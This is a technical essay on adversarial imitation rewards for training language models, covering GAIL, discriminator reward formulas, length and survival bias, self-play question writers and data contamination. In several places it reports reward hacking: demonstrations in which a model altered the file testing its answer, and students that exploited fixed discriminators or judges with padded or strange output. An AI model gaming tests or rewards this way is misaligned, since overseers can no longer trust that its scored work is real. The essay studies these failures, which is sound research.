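*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) brought the formula −ln(1 − D) into reinforcement learning by applying the GAN to sequences of actions. In this method, usually called GAIL, a system learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state, from a set of recordings of an expert at work. The system can't get more recordings from the expert, and it has no task reward.

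The simplest approach is behavioural cloning, which trains the system to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. Training a language model to predict the next token is behavioural cloning, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. Errors compound under this method, because a small mistake takes the system into a state the expert never visited, where its predictions are worse and it makes a larger mistake. The older alternative, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour and then trains a policy on it. This avoids the compounding but takes a lot of computation, because every revision of the reward requires another round of reinforcement learning.

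Ho and Ermon simplified the problem by using the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. No two policies have the same occupancy measure, so a system that matches the expert's measure behaves like the expert. They proved that inverse reinforcement learning followed by ordinary reinforcement learning is equivalent to bringing the system's measure close to the expert's. Exact matching would be useless in practice, because the system would have to avoid every situation missing from the recordings. So they chose a looser standard of closeness, which they could calculate by training a discriminator to distinguish the expert's state-action pairs from the system's. Up to a constant, it is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and stays finite even when they don't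 overlap.

The procedure has a simple loop. The system acts for a while under its current policy. The discriminator takes a training step on the resulting state-action pairs and the expert's. Then the policy takes a small step that makes highly rated pairs more frequent, and the loop repeats. (In the original paper D is the probability that a pair came from the system, so the formulas there look reversed.)

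Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to running with a humanoid body. The experts were conventionally trained policies. GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, however few recordings it had. On the humanoid task it equalled the expert at every sample size, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60%. Behavioural cloning did better on one task, reaching for a target. Two other methods in the comparison used a weighted sum of hand-chosen features instead of a neural network, and one descended from the 2004 method by Abbeel and Ng that Christiano had criticised. Both did worse than choosing actions at random on a four-legged walking task.

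GAIL needs few expert demonstrations but a lot of practice. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports that GAIL can learn from as few as 200 recorded expert steps but may need as many as 25 million steps of its own. For a language model, practice means writing texts for the discriminator to score, which takes a lot of computation but no human involvement.

### Which version trains best

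Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents to find out which design choices matter, including the form of the reward. Their ten tasks involved simulated walking robots and a five-fingered hand. When the demonstrations came from another trained system, the log ratio did best and ln D was close behind. When they came from people, −ln(1 − D) did best. The human demonstrations covered only a couple of tasks with the hand, so this is thin evidence about human text. Clipping very large rewards brought only small gains for −ln(1 − D) and none for the log ratio, so these results offer no reason to clip the log ratio, which would give it a floor too.

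They also included a fourth reward, corresponding to the KL divergence in Sullivan and Koller's direction, from the demonstrator to the learner. This reward is −ℓ · exp(ℓ), where ℓ is the log ratio. It falls without limit for anything the learner does too rarely, so in principle it protects variety. It did much worse than the others, and Chirra, Teoh and colleagues also got poor results from it in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025). Both groups suspect that the cause is the exponential, which can make the rewards enormous.

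Chirra and colleagues then had a language model generate new reward formulas and kept those that brought a learner closest to its expert in a simple video game. The best of 200 candidates was an S-shaped curve that gives almost no reward to behaviour the discriminator confidently rejects. They argue that −ln(1 − D) rewards such behaviour too much. In their runs, nearly random behaviour had a log ratio of about −2, for which −ln(1 − D) still gives a reward of 0.13. Compared with GAIL on that game, the new formula brought the learner 20% closer to the expert and raised its score by 12.5%. It also beat GAIL on most measures in games and control tasks that the search had not used.

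However, this formula gives 0 to output the discriminator classifies as certainly machine-made, 0.25 to output it cannot classify either way, and never more than 1. Chirra and colleagues suspect that these narrow limits are part of why it trains so steadily. The limits would also make it even easier for a task reward to outweigh than −ln(1 − D), since at λ = 1 a task gain of 0.25 would be enough to draw the model away from text the discriminator cannot classify. None of these experiments included a task reward that conflicted with imitation, so they measure how well each formula teaches a system to imitate, not how well it would restrain a system rewarded for doing something else.

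### Whole answers and single steps

GAIL scores every step, while the music and distillation systems give one score to a finished piece. Scoring each step shows more precisely where the model went wrong, but it also makes the total score depend on the number of steps, which can distort what the model learns.

Kostrikov and colleagues show the distortion in a world with two rooms and a goal. The expert goes from the first room to the second and then to the goal. A learner does the same but goes back to the first room once before finishing. The step from the first room to the second makes up half of the moves for both, so the best discriminator gives it 0.5. It gives the final step 2/3 and the backward step 0. With −ln(1 − D) as the reward, those steps earn 0.69, 1.10 and 0. If each step counts for 1% less than the one before it, the expert's direct route earns about 1.78 in total and the detour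 earns about 2.44. The discriminator is right to give the backward step 0, since the expert never takes it, but that score produces a reward of zero rather than a penalty, and going back lets the learner collect another 0.69.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this survival bias, and describes the opposite problem with ln D. Because ln D is never positive, the learner can reduce its total penalty by ending the episode as soon as possible. The log ratio can be positive or negative, but Kostrikov and colleagues point out that it is mostly negative early in training, when the learner is easy to recognise, so it can also lead the learner to stop early.

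The same would happen if a discriminator scored text token by token. Suppose a model already writes exactly as people do, so that D is 0.5 at every token. Under −ln(1 − D), a 100-token answer scores 69 and a 200-token answer scores 139, which would far outweigh a task reward of 1 for being correct. Under ln D, the longer answer scores −139, so the model does best by writing almost nothing. Under the log ratio, both answers score 0. The discriminator would eventually learn to recognise padded answers, but −ln(1 − D) is never negative, so padding could never lower an answer's score.

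This bias can also make a method look better than it is. In five of the ten tasks that Orsini and colleagues used, an episode lasted longer when the robot did well, for instance by not falling over. On these tasks −ln(1 − D) far outperformed the other rewards, but the advantage vanished when the researchers added a correction that Kostrikov and colleagues had proposed. Much of the apparent skill at imitation had therefore come from a reward for prolonging the episode. With the correction, the discriminator also scores the finished state, so ending too early or too late can count against the learner. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* argues that this fails when an episode can end in several ways and only some of them complete the task. An answer can likewise end because it is complete or because the model gave up.

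Scoring the whole answer once removes the direct reward for length, but it makes the choice between the formulas matter more. The log ratio of a whole text is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens, each given the text before it, so small oddities add up. For example, 200 tokens with a log ratio of −0.05 each give the answer a score of −10. With −ln(1 − D), however, an answer that is recognisably machine-made in every sentence scores no lower than one with a single slip that gives it away.

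The patterns a discriminator can catch also depend on what counts as a step and what information it receives with each step. In jessicata's stock-trading example, where only the full record of trades is dangerous, a discriminator that received each decision with only the current market price would detect nothing wrong. Matching occupancy measures would not help, because they count actions in states and the state here leaves out the record. If the state included all the earlier decisions, the pattern would at least be present in the discriminator's input. In text, the state includes everything written so far in the same answer, but not what the model wrote in other conversations. Some discriminators receive less. The one in Wu and colleagues' system judges the chords without the melody, so it can assess whether a progression is realistic but not whether it fits the tune. The task reward has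 to cover the fit.

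## Which human questions and answers the discriminator learns from

The p in these formulas is a text's probability under the human sample, so in practice "human" means whatever the developers put in that sample. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained language models on three tasks, each with a very different sample, and used a discriminator's score as part of the reward. For bug fixing, they used corrections that programmers had submitted to coding competitions. For fiction, they used Reddit stories that readers had scored highly. For an arithmetic puzzle, another language model, o4-mini, wrote the demonstrations, and 10% of these contained a cheat that altered the file that tested the answer.

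A model that matched the puzzle sample exactly would cheat about 10% of the time. The trained model cheated only about 1% of the time, so it lost most of a habit that the demonstrations contained. This is good for cheating, but it would be a fault if the habit were a regional idiom or a less common way of getting the right answer.

### The question, the answer or the pair

Developers also have to choose which parts of an exchange the discriminator receives. Each choice leaves some bad outputs that look perfectly human.

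| The discriminator receives | An output it would wrongly accept |
|---|---|
| The question | "Who founded the Methodist church?", written as a question about a passage on volcanoes |
| The answer | "Water it once a month and keep it in the sun", in reply to "How long should I boil an egg?" |
| The question and the answer | "It opened in 1931", in reply to a question about a bridge that opened in 1913 |

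A discriminator that sees only answers can fail completely. Suppose half of all users ask how long to boil an egg and half ask how often to water a cactus. People reply "seven minutes" and "once a month", but a model always swaps the two replies. It still gives each reply half the time, as people do, so even the best answer-only discriminator rates every reply 50% likely to be human. A discriminator that sees the question with the answer can reject every swapped reply, because people never give that answer to that question.

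The log ratio for a question-answer pair is the sum of two parts, one for the question and one for the answer given the question. If users write the questions, only the answer's part should matter, but the human and model answers then need to respond to the same questions. If the human answers came from a cookery forum and the model's from a bank's customer service, the discriminator could identify almost every pair by its topic without learning how people phrase an answer. Damani and colleagues avoided this in bug fixing by giving the discriminator the problem, the faulty program and a proposed fix, so that human and machine fixes addressed the same fault.

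The discriminator also received the model's fix without the written reasoning, because the programmers had submitted only code and any reasoning would have identified the model immediately. As a result, the penalty doesn't apply to the reasoning, where Sullivan and Koller found their most severe example of drift. For stories, the discriminator received only another model's short description of the plot, style and tone, because a discriminator given full stories relied heavily on their length. The penalty therefore encouraged human-like plots and tones but had little direct effect on individual sentences.

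### An early test on questions

Hosking and Riedel tried an adversarial penalty on questions in 2019. Their generator received a passage and the position of an answer within it, and had to write a question that the answer fitted. The human sample was SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions and answers, which offered only one human question for each passage and answer. The generator first learned to predict these questions word by word. Reinforcement learning then adjusted it using one or more of three rewards:

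- how probable a separate language model found the question,
- how well a question-answering system answered it,
- how likely a discriminator thought it was to come from SQuAD.

The discriminator received the passage, the question and the answer together. One version trained once on the original generator's questions and then stayed fixed, while the adversarial version kept learning alongside the generator.

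One passage described how Methodist beliefs go back to the church's founders, including John and Charles Wesley. The human question was "who were two of the founders of the united methodist church ?" The generator wrote "who founded the church 's founders ?" with the fixed discriminator and "who were two western methodist practices ?" with the adversarial one. Both have the form of a question but make no sense for the passage. The generator trained with the language-model reward alone repeated the phrase "according to the writings of the church 's founders" over and over.

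Three workers rated 300 questions from 1 to 5 for fluency and for relevance to the passage and answer.

| Questions from | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.67 | 4.72 |
| The generator before reinforcement learning | 3.34 | 3.12 |
| The generator with the language-model and answering rewards | 3.05 | 2.75 |
| The generator with those rewards and the adversarial discriminator | 2.89 | 2.82 |

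Hosking and Riedel concluded that the discriminator had not learned a useful distinction and only added noise. The ratings alone don't quite establish this, because the workers never rated a generator trained with the discriminator as its only reward. The automatic scores are stronger evidence, because they show that the discriminator classified more questions as human even as the questions turned into gibberish. Training on the answering reward alone, which produced "who in anglicans ?", raised the share classified as human by 5.4 percentage points, compared with only 2.5 for training against the fixed discriminator itself.

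This is weak evidence about current systems. The 2019 generator was a small network that had trouble writing grammatical questions. Damani and colleagues' discriminator started as a copy of the language model whose output it judged, so it had that model's language ability before it was trained to tell human text from machine text. Current models rarely have trouble with grammar, so their bad questions have other faults.

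### Models that write their own training questions

Many recent systems start without any human questions. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) give a "proposer" model only a topic, such as algebra word problems, and train it together with a solver. R-Zero works similarly, and its share of valid questions roughly halved in five rounds.

The questions can become strange while the English stays good. Kuba and colleagues give three of their challenger's instructions from different stages of training. After 500 iterations, it generated a question about how Montessori and traditional classrooms differ in their approach to student-led projects. After 1,000, it generated a request for a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres using only a 12-litre scuba tank. After 1,500, it generated a request for a new programming language, combining Python and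 Haskell, in under 1,000 characters. Few people would make the last two requests, though these are only three examples.

Systems that write questions about images show a similar pattern. In *From Blind Spots to Gains* (2026), three language models rated questions from a system called VisPlay on a five-point scale. Average quality held at about 3.75 for two rounds, then fell to 3.32 in the third, when the questions still scored 3.91 for clarity but only 2.98 for whether the image contained enough information to answer them. *RISE* (2026) reports that without quality control, such systems write questions that earn reward but cover fewer and fewer skills. In *V-Zero* (2026), the share of valid questions rose from 64.9% to 99.1% after one round, but a question counted as valid if it had four answer options and the right formatting tags, even if it was meaningless.

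*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues that long self-play without human text or human partners would not keep a model's language natural, even if the model had first learned from human writing. That would be a reason for self-play systems to score their questions for naturalness, but few do, and none of those described here trains a discriminator on human questions.

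Bailey and colleagues use a frozen copy of the starting model, which they call the "Guide", to score each invented theorem for how relevant it is to an unsolved problem and how "clean and natural" it is. In practice, natural means that the theorem has a simple conclusion and no redundant premises. They developed these criteria by reading the output of a long trial run and instructing the Guide to mark down the flaws they found. Conclusions stayed about as long as those in the original problem set with the Guide, but grew to nearly ten times that length without it. The Guide had a much smaller effect on problem solving. They estimate that the solver would eventually solve 67.1% of the target problems with the Guide and 65.5% without it, and they advise caution about differences below 1.1 points.

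Yu and colleagues directly show the question writer up to five human questions as examples each time. These come from a 1% or 5% sample of a collection of 232,000. The text of their paper also describes a reward for similarity to the human questions, but the formula and algorithm don't include it, so it is unclear whether they used one. With the larger of their two models, the average score over nine benchmarks was 53.7 for R-Zero, 55.1 with 1% of the human questions and 56.7 with 5%. The solver also trained on the human questions, so the gain didn't come only from better machine-written questions.

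*Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) rewards similarity, but for software bugs instead of questions. One model inserts a bug into a working program and another repairs it. Unit tests can confirm that the program fails, but not that a programmer would make that mistake, so the bugs become unrealistic. To counter this, the method rewards bugs whose numerical representation is close to a small reference set, and also mixes reference bugs into the repair model's training. Together, these changes raised the share of bugs repaired by 7 percentage points on average, but by only 3.4 points for bugs made by people. A fixed similarity score takes less compute than a discriminator and is easier to keep stable, but it can't detect when a model starts producing the same realistic bug repeatedly.

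A discriminator could also detect when a model asks one type of question too often. Suppose a type of problem makes up 20% of a model's questions and 1% of a human collection. The best discriminator would rate such a question about 5% likely to be human, for a log ratio of −3.0, and the penalty would shrink as the model asked fewer of them. Nobody would have to define the type beforehand. R-Zero's repetition penalty, by contrast, split its most common type into 22 clusters, each of which received a smaller penalty than the whole type should have. The discriminator would still have to recognise a reworded problem as the same problem.

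The discriminator would have more trouble with invalid questions. If nearly every question in the human sample is valid, a missing condition is a sign of machine writing, but the discriminator can use that sign only if it can detect that something is missing. Li and colleagues address invalid questions directly in R-Quest. They first train the solver to reply "INVALID" to flawed questions. The question writer then loses reward if more than half of the solver's nine attempts give that reply, and it gets no reward if a frozen model finds the same type of problem among eight other questions from the batch. After ten rounds, R-Quest scored 5.75 points above the untrained model on seven mathematics benchmarks, while R-Zero scored 11.57 points below it. Neither check tests whether a person would have written the question. For training a solver, validity and variety probably matter more than naturalness.

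Human questions can still have qualities worth copying. In *IntelliAsk* (2026), people rated questions about research papers for effort, evidence and grounding in the paper, with up to one point for each. Human questions scored 1.57 out of 3, and those from OpenAI's o3 scored 0.80. Fine-tuning a model on human examples mostly taught it their surface style. A discriminator trained on the same examples might also learn mostly style, since that is the easiest difference to learn. But once the model had copied the style, the discriminator would have to use another difference, and the lack of evidence in the model's questions would be an obvious one.

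### Keeping only the successful answers

A human sample contains failures unless someone removes them, and on hard problems these failures can lead to a large penalty for correct answers. Suppose people solve a problem 1% of the time, and a model always solves it in the same words that successful people use. The model gives each correct answer 100 times as often as people do, so each one has a log ratio of −4.6. This penalty comes entirely from the model being right more often. It disappears if the human sample contains only successful answers.

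Successful answers take a lot of work to collect, however. At a 1% success rate, collecting 1,000 usable answers would take about 100,000 attempts, or 50,000 hours at half an hour each. If no person can do the task, there will be no successful examples to collect, which also limits how useful the method can be.

Checking mistakes also matter more when right answers are rare. If only 100 of 10,000 attempts are right, a checker that accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones will accept 100 right answers and 99 wrong ones, so about half of the accepted answers are wrong. The wrong answers it accepts are also likely to be the convincing ones.

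In the discussion under *The AI That Pretends To Be Human*, Houshalter and a reply that appears to be Christiano's disagreed about whether this filter makes a separate task reward unnecessary, but they had different comparisons in mind. In the reply, the discriminator compares successful human answers with everything the model writes, so a mistake is a sign of machine writing. In Houshalter's version, the discriminator judges answers on the assumption that they are all correct, so correctness has to be rewarded separately.

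Damani and colleagues follow Houshalter's approach. Of the model's outputs, their discriminator trains only on those that pass the task's automatic check. The reward for a passing output is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that it is human, and the reward for a failing output is zero. They also tried using the discriminator's estimate as the only reward. In bug fixing, this produced small, human-like edits but did not improve accuracy, whereas the combined reward raised accuracy from 50% to 65%. Their explanation is that an example readily shows how small a human edit is, but not what makes it correct.

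This discriminator evidently didn't learn to recognise correct code well enough to replace the tests. The result comes from one task and one model with 7 billion parameters, and a stronger discriminator might do better. Still, where a reliable check exists, there is little reason to train the discriminator to do the same job.

For problems that people almost never solve, Houshalter suggested discarding any solution that a person would have less than a 1% chance of inventing. This rule can exclude every right answer. For example, if 1% of people solve a problem, half of them with one solution and half with another, each solution has a 0.5% chance and the rule discards both.

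### Machine text in the human sample

The human sample may also contain text that no human wrote. Suppose the model in training wrote a fraction c of it. The sample's distribution is then (1 − c) times the true human distribution plus c times the model's own. A text's probability under the sample, p, is therefore at least c times q, its probability under the model. This gives

ln(p/q) ≥ ln c,

so no output can cost the model more than λ ln(1/c), however inhuman it is. At λ = 1, the limit is 4.6 if c is 1%, 2.3 if c is 10% and 0.69 if c is 50%.

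With a clean sample and λ = 2, the best model in the four-answer example gave the rare but highly rewarded fourth answer 0.65% of the time. If the current model kept supplying 10% of the sample, that share would rise to about 86%, even though the discriminator's estimates would still match the sample perfectly. The previous section's guarantee that a model never writes what people never write would also fail, because the discriminator would count the model's own text as human.

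This limit applies in full only if the contamination comes from the current model, as it might if developers kept collecting new text from a website where users post the model's answers. If an earlier version wrote the machine text, the limit is higher for any output that has since become more common. For example, if training has made an output 100 times as probable, its penalty can be up to 4.6 higher at λ = 1. The discriminator can therefore still detect new oddities, but it treats the earlier version's habits as partly human. Text from an unrelated model weakens the penalty only for outputs that both models tend to write.

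Paying people to write new answers doesn't guarantee that the answers are human-written. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, gave crowd workers a summarising task and estimated that 33% to 46% of them had used a language model for it. Developers can avoid most machine text by using only writing from before about 2022, when chatbots became popular. But then the discriminator can recognise the model's text by any mention of a later event, and the model would lose reward for being up to date. Giving the discriminator both question and answer doesn't help much, because a sample that old has no human answers to questions about later events.

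### Whose writing counts as human

Even a sample written entirely by people can leave out many kinds of writer. The best-known evidence that this matters comes from the detectors that schools use to catch machine-written essays. *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of these essays machine-written, but they rarely mislabelled essays by American eighth-graders. When ChatGPT rewrote the non-native speakers' essays with richer vocabulary, the figure fell to about 12%. Many detectors of the time treated predictable wording as a sign of machine writing, and people writing in a second language tend to use common words.

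Later work suggests that this bias is avoidable. Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting ChatGPT-Generated Essays in a Large-Scale Writing Assessment*, built detectors from a carefully chosen sample of essays for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, and found no evidence of bias against non-native speakers. This suggests that the bias depends more on the choice of writers and features than on anything inherent in telling human text from machine text. However, the essays all came from one exam, and the result does not show that the detectors on sale today are fair.

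A discriminator that mistakes plain English for machine writing trains the model to stop writing plain English. This can happen even if the discriminator's estimates are exactly right for its sample. Suppose 2% of the human answers are in simple English for learners, but 20% of the model's answers are, because that share of its users needs them. A discriminator that receives only the answer gives this style a human-to-model log ratio of ln(0.02/0.20) ≈ −2.3, so the model loses reward for giving those users the answers they need.

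A discriminator that also receives the question can learn that people use simpler language when answering a language learner, provided the human sample includes such answers. Otherwise, it can compare the model's answers only with those of fluent writers, and a higher λ pushes the model further towards writing like them.

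## Training the model and the discriminator together: failures, remedies and results

The penalty formulas assume that the discriminator is accurate on the model's current output. Most of the method's problems in practice arise because the discriminator learns from a limited number of examples while the model keeps changing, and because each update to one network changes what the other has to learn.

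### The training loop

Training usually begins with a warm-up. Developers fine-tune the language model on the human sample so that its text isn't too easy to recognise at the start, and they give the discriminator some practice on the result. They then repeat these steps:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and have the model write several answers to each.
2. Score every answer with the discriminator and, if there is one, the task reward, and combine the scores.
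3. Update the model by policy gradient, the usual reinforcement learning step, with the combined scores as the reward.
4. Train the discriminator for a step on a mix of human answers and the answers the model has just written.
5. Return to step 1 with both updated networks.

If the model also writes questions, step 1 starts from a topic or a few example questions. Some systems train the discriminator before scoring instead of after.

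Chi and colleagues used distillation, which trains a small "student" model to reproduce the answers of a stronger "teacher". Their teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, so the "real" answers came from another language model and not from people. They used 200,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, and the student generated eight answers to each prompt in the adversarial phase. The discriminator started as a copy of the student with an extra layer that outputs a score. Training a student with 14 billion parameters took about 30 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 processors.

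### Early attempts with text

Researchers tried this loop on text before large language models existed. In 2017, SeqGAN used the discriminator's score as a reward to get around the missing derivatives, and MaliGAN and LeakGAN also relied on reinforcement learning. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) recount in *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* that these systems were unstable and notorious for mode collapse. They generally did worse than ordinary likelihood training, in which a model learns to predict the next token.

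Mode collapse can start when the discriminator hasn't yet learned to reject a particular sentence, such as "The weather is nice today". The generator gets a high score for that sentence and writes it more often. The discriminator then learns to reject it, and the generator moves to another sentence that the discriminator still accepts. This cycle can continue without the generator ever acquiring the variety of human writing. Lost variety is hard to recover because the generator can't get a reward for a sentence it no longer writes. Likelihood training doesn't have this problem, since its loss covers every text in the human sample and is large if the model gives any of them a tiny probability.

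Mode collapse can also make a generator seem better than it is, because each sample may look good by itself. An ordinary language model can also trade variety for quality by choosing its most probable words more often, so a fair comparison has to measure both.

Wu and colleagues, who built the chord accompanist, write that adversarial methods were successful in images, audio and text until about 2020 but have mostly been out of favour since large language models arrived. This is probably because likelihood training was simpler and kept producing better text as models grew. The early failures and Hosking and Riedel's test on questions are both weak evidence about today's fluent models, but the same kinds of failure still occur.

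### Keeping the discriminator at the right strength

A discriminator can be too good for the model to learn from. Suppose it rates all eight answers to a prompt between 0.01% and 0.02% likely to be human. Many systems divide each answer's distance from the average by the spread of the scores, so these tiny differences affect the model as much as large ones would. This helps if the answer rated 0.02% really is the most human-like. But the differences may be mostly noise, because when a discriminator already confidently rejects all eight answers, ranking them correctly would barely reduce its training loss.

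Chi and colleagues found some signs of this. They had GPT-4o grade each student answer against a reference answer, on a scale where 50 means equally good. A student with 3 billion parameters scored 48.9 when its discriminator was the same size and 47.8 when the discriminator had 7 billion. Skipping the warm-up lowered a 7-billion-parameter student's score from 50.8 to 49.7. They attribute this drop to the discriminator recognising the student too easily when it had no warm-up.

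A discriminator that was too weak did more damage. Without the discriminator's warm-up, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 from fine-tuning on GPT-5-Chat's answers alone. In another test, Chi and colleagues trained a discriminator on a frozen student's output, then stopped updating the discriminator and trained the student against it. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting the discriminator with answers of up to 1,300 tokens, while GPT-5-Chat's averaged about 330. When the discriminator kept learning, this did not happen over thousands of steps.

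A general-purpose language model asked whether a text sounds human is also a fixed discriminator, and it has the same weakness. *Echo-N1* (2025) describes a conversational model whose reward from such a judge kept rising while its output became strange, so the researchers trained their own judge. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) keeps a language model as judge but limits what the model can gain by exploiting it. The judge compares the model's reply with a real user's on a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 means the model's reply is more likely to be the human one. Any score above 5 counts as 5, on the reasoning that a reply that looks much more human than a real one has probably exploited the judge. The cap removes the incentive to exaggerate human mannerisms, but it doesn't help if the judge gives nonsense a 5.

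Wu and colleagues control the discriminator's strength by limiting how often they update it. For the first 200 updates of the chord model, the discriminator gets one update for every five of the model's. After that, it gets an update only if the average adversarial reward over the model's last three updates is above 1.0. The reward is −ln(1 − D), so this threshold corresponds to a D of about 63%, and the discriminator stays frozen until the model is fooling it. Over 1,000 updates of the model, the discriminator got only 67, with 40 in the first phase and 27 in the second.

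This gives the model a steady target, but between updates the model trains against a fixed discriminator, as Chi and colleagues' cheating student did. The schedule works only if every exploit pushes the average reward above 1.0, which triggers an update. An exploit that the discriminator rated 50% likely to be human would earn a reward of only 0.69, so the discriminator would never learn to reject it.

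### Shifting rewards, forgotten tricks and memorised examples

Frequent updates to the discriminator cause a different problem, because the model's reward keeps changing. Damani and colleagues saw this with the discriminator that judged complete stories largely by their length. The length of the model's stories swung widely during training, and training was steadier when the discriminator received short descriptions instead.

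Rewards can also shift because a discriminator trained only on the latest answers can forget what it learned from earlier ones, a problem Ma and colleagues address. Suppose a student sometimes invents facts and sometimes gives unhelpful refusals. If one update makes refusals much more common, the discriminator's next batches will contain few invented facts. It may then lose its ability to recognise them, and the student can increase its reward by inventing facts again.

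As a remedy, they keep a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons between the teacher's and the student's answers and draw half of each discriminator batch from it. Only the discriminator trains on the old answers, while the student still learns from the scores of answers it has just written.

With the pool, the discriminator compares the teacher's probability of giving an answer with (q + h)/2, where q is the answer's probability under the current student and h is its share of the pool. If the student has stopped using a trick, q is near zero but h is not, so the discriminator still learns to reject it. A new trick has an h of zero, so the discriminator treats it as half as common as it is. This raises the trick's log ratio by ln 2, or 0.69, which is a small drawback. The pool also damps overreactions. In the example where the teacher gives one answer 80% of the time and the student gives it 20%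 of the time, the difference between the two answers' scores falls from 2.77 to 2.01 if each answer makes up half the pool.

In one training run, the pool made the discriminator's accuracy steadier. The standard deviation fell from 8.7 to 6.8 percentage points, and accuracy dropped below 50% once over 748 updates instead of six times. The pool holds comparisons from only the last 16 updates, so it should help with rapid swings, but the discriminator could still forget a trick that the student stopped using before then.

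Finally, a discriminator may memorise the human sample. It then recognises particular texts instead of learning what human texts have in common, and it gives new text a lower score even when that text is human-like. Wu and colleagues suspect that this happened when they gave their discriminator the melody as well as the chords. The chords became less varied and fitted the melody less well than when the discriminator was given only the chords. This is a problem for language models, because the discriminator needs the questions, which also make individual human examples easier to recognise. The human sample therefore probably has to be larger.

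Developers can test whether the discriminator has memorised its training examples by using it to score human text held out of training. Wu, Wang and Yao did this and found that the held-out text scored similarly to the human text their discriminator had trained on.

### What the discriminator did for the accompanist

Wu and colleagues' music study is the most thorough test of adding a discriminator to a task reward, and its real data are songs that people wrote. The model has to choose each chord before it knows the melody note that will sound with it. It first learned to predict chords from about 23,000 pop and folk songs in three collections. Reinforcement learning then gave it practice in recovering from a bad chord or a surprising turn in the melody, which it hadn't got from the finished songs because they contain few mistakes.

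The task reward came from networks that estimated whether the chords and melody belonged together. Four fixed rules also penalised invalid output, long silences, stopping early and playing one chord more than four times in a row. The adversarial reward had the same weight as the other two parts. For comparison, Wu and colleagues trained a version that lacked only the discriminator. It still had a KL penalty for diverging from a reference model that was given the whole melody in advance, and a small bonus for less predictable choices. They also trained ReaLchords, an earlier accompaniment model without the bonus.

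The table gives their results on melodies from the test set and from Wikifonia, a collection the chord model never trained on. Harmony is the share of time that the melody note belongs to the chord. Diversity is roughly the number of distinct chord patterns.

| System | Harmony, test set | Diversity, test set | Harmony, Wikifonia | Diversity, Wikifonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
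| ReaLchords | 0.484 | 21.0 | 0.475 | 8.4 |
| Without the discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| With the discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| Human chords | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

On the test set, the discriminator closed about 82% of the gap in diversity between the version without it and the human chords, without reducing harmony. Diversity rose by much more than it varied between three training runs, but harmony rose by only about as much as it varied. The discriminator also raised diversity under a different reinforcement learning algorithm, from 16.9 to 26.6.

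Wu and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty isn't enough to prevent the repetition, but they tried only one strength of the penalty. Their results show that adding a discriminator to a KL penalty can help, but a better-tuned penalty might have been enough on its own.

Wu and colleagues also paired the accompanist with a second model that improvised melodies. Adding the discriminator raised harmony from 0.540 to 0.648 and diversity from 5.7 to 12.9, but the model trained only to predict scored higher on both, with 0.650 and 18.1. They attributed this to the melody model having learned to accommodate its accompanist. Consistent with this explanation, the prediction-only model's advantage in harmony disappeared with human players.

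Twelve experienced musicians then played with the adversarial system, ReaLchords and the system trained only to predict, without knowing which was which. With each system, they played a set melody, improvised with a change of key and improvised while watching the upcoming chords. The adversarial system had the highest average ratings for how well its harmony matched, how quickly it adapted and how much control the player felt. Its lead over ReaLchords was statistically significant for speed of adaptation and control, but not for harmony. One musician complained that ReaLchords kept giving them the same two chords.

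But the musicians' ratings don't isolate the discriminator's effect. ReaLchords had trained on only one of the three song collections and lacked the bonus for less predictable choices. None of the musicians played with the version that differed only in lacking a discriminator. They also rated the systems as partners, not on whether the chords sounded like a person's.

Changing the weights showed that the discriminator had to be combined with the other rewards. Doubling its weight lowered harmony on the test set from 0.497 to 0.456 without improving diversity. Removing the four rules did more harm, because the model began writing sequences that were not valid chords. Real songs never contain such sequences, so the discriminator should have recognised them easily. Restoring only the rule against invalid output fixed the problem.

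Two features of the system could explain why the discriminator failed to prevent this. With −ln(1 − D), a large enough task reward can outweigh detection even when the discriminator is certain. The update threshold could also have stopped the discriminator from training while it was still uncertain about the new sequences. In either case, the experiment shows the risk of omitting a simple check on the assumption that a discriminator makes it unnecessary.

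### When the "real" answers come from a teacher

Chi and colleagues used no task reward, so their experiments test how well a student can imitate a source of answers, not whether a discriminator restrains a model with another goal. They compared adversarial training with ordinary fine-tuning on the same GPT-5-Chat answers, using five students with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. Every student scored higher with adversarial training than with fine-tuning on all four test sets. On prompts similar to those in training, the largest student scored 50.0 before distillation, 50.6 after fine-tuning and 52.1 after adversarial training. In nearly all the comparisons, human annotators preferred the adversarial students' answers more than half the time and the other model's less than 30% of the time.

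Better answers aren't necessarily closer imitations. The student trained with the discriminator scored 52.1, whereas a perfect copy of GPT-5-Chat would have scored 51.7, as GPT-5-Chat itself did. The student's answers averaged 439 tokens on these prompts, a third more than GPT-5-Chat's. Ordinary fine-tuning produced a much closer average of 319, and the fine-tuned student also shared more short sequences of words with GPT-5-Chat. Chi and colleagues regard this overlap as superficial copying, and for distillation they may be right. But someone who wanted the student's text to resemble GPT-5-Chat's answers would have some reason to prefer ordinary fine-tuning.

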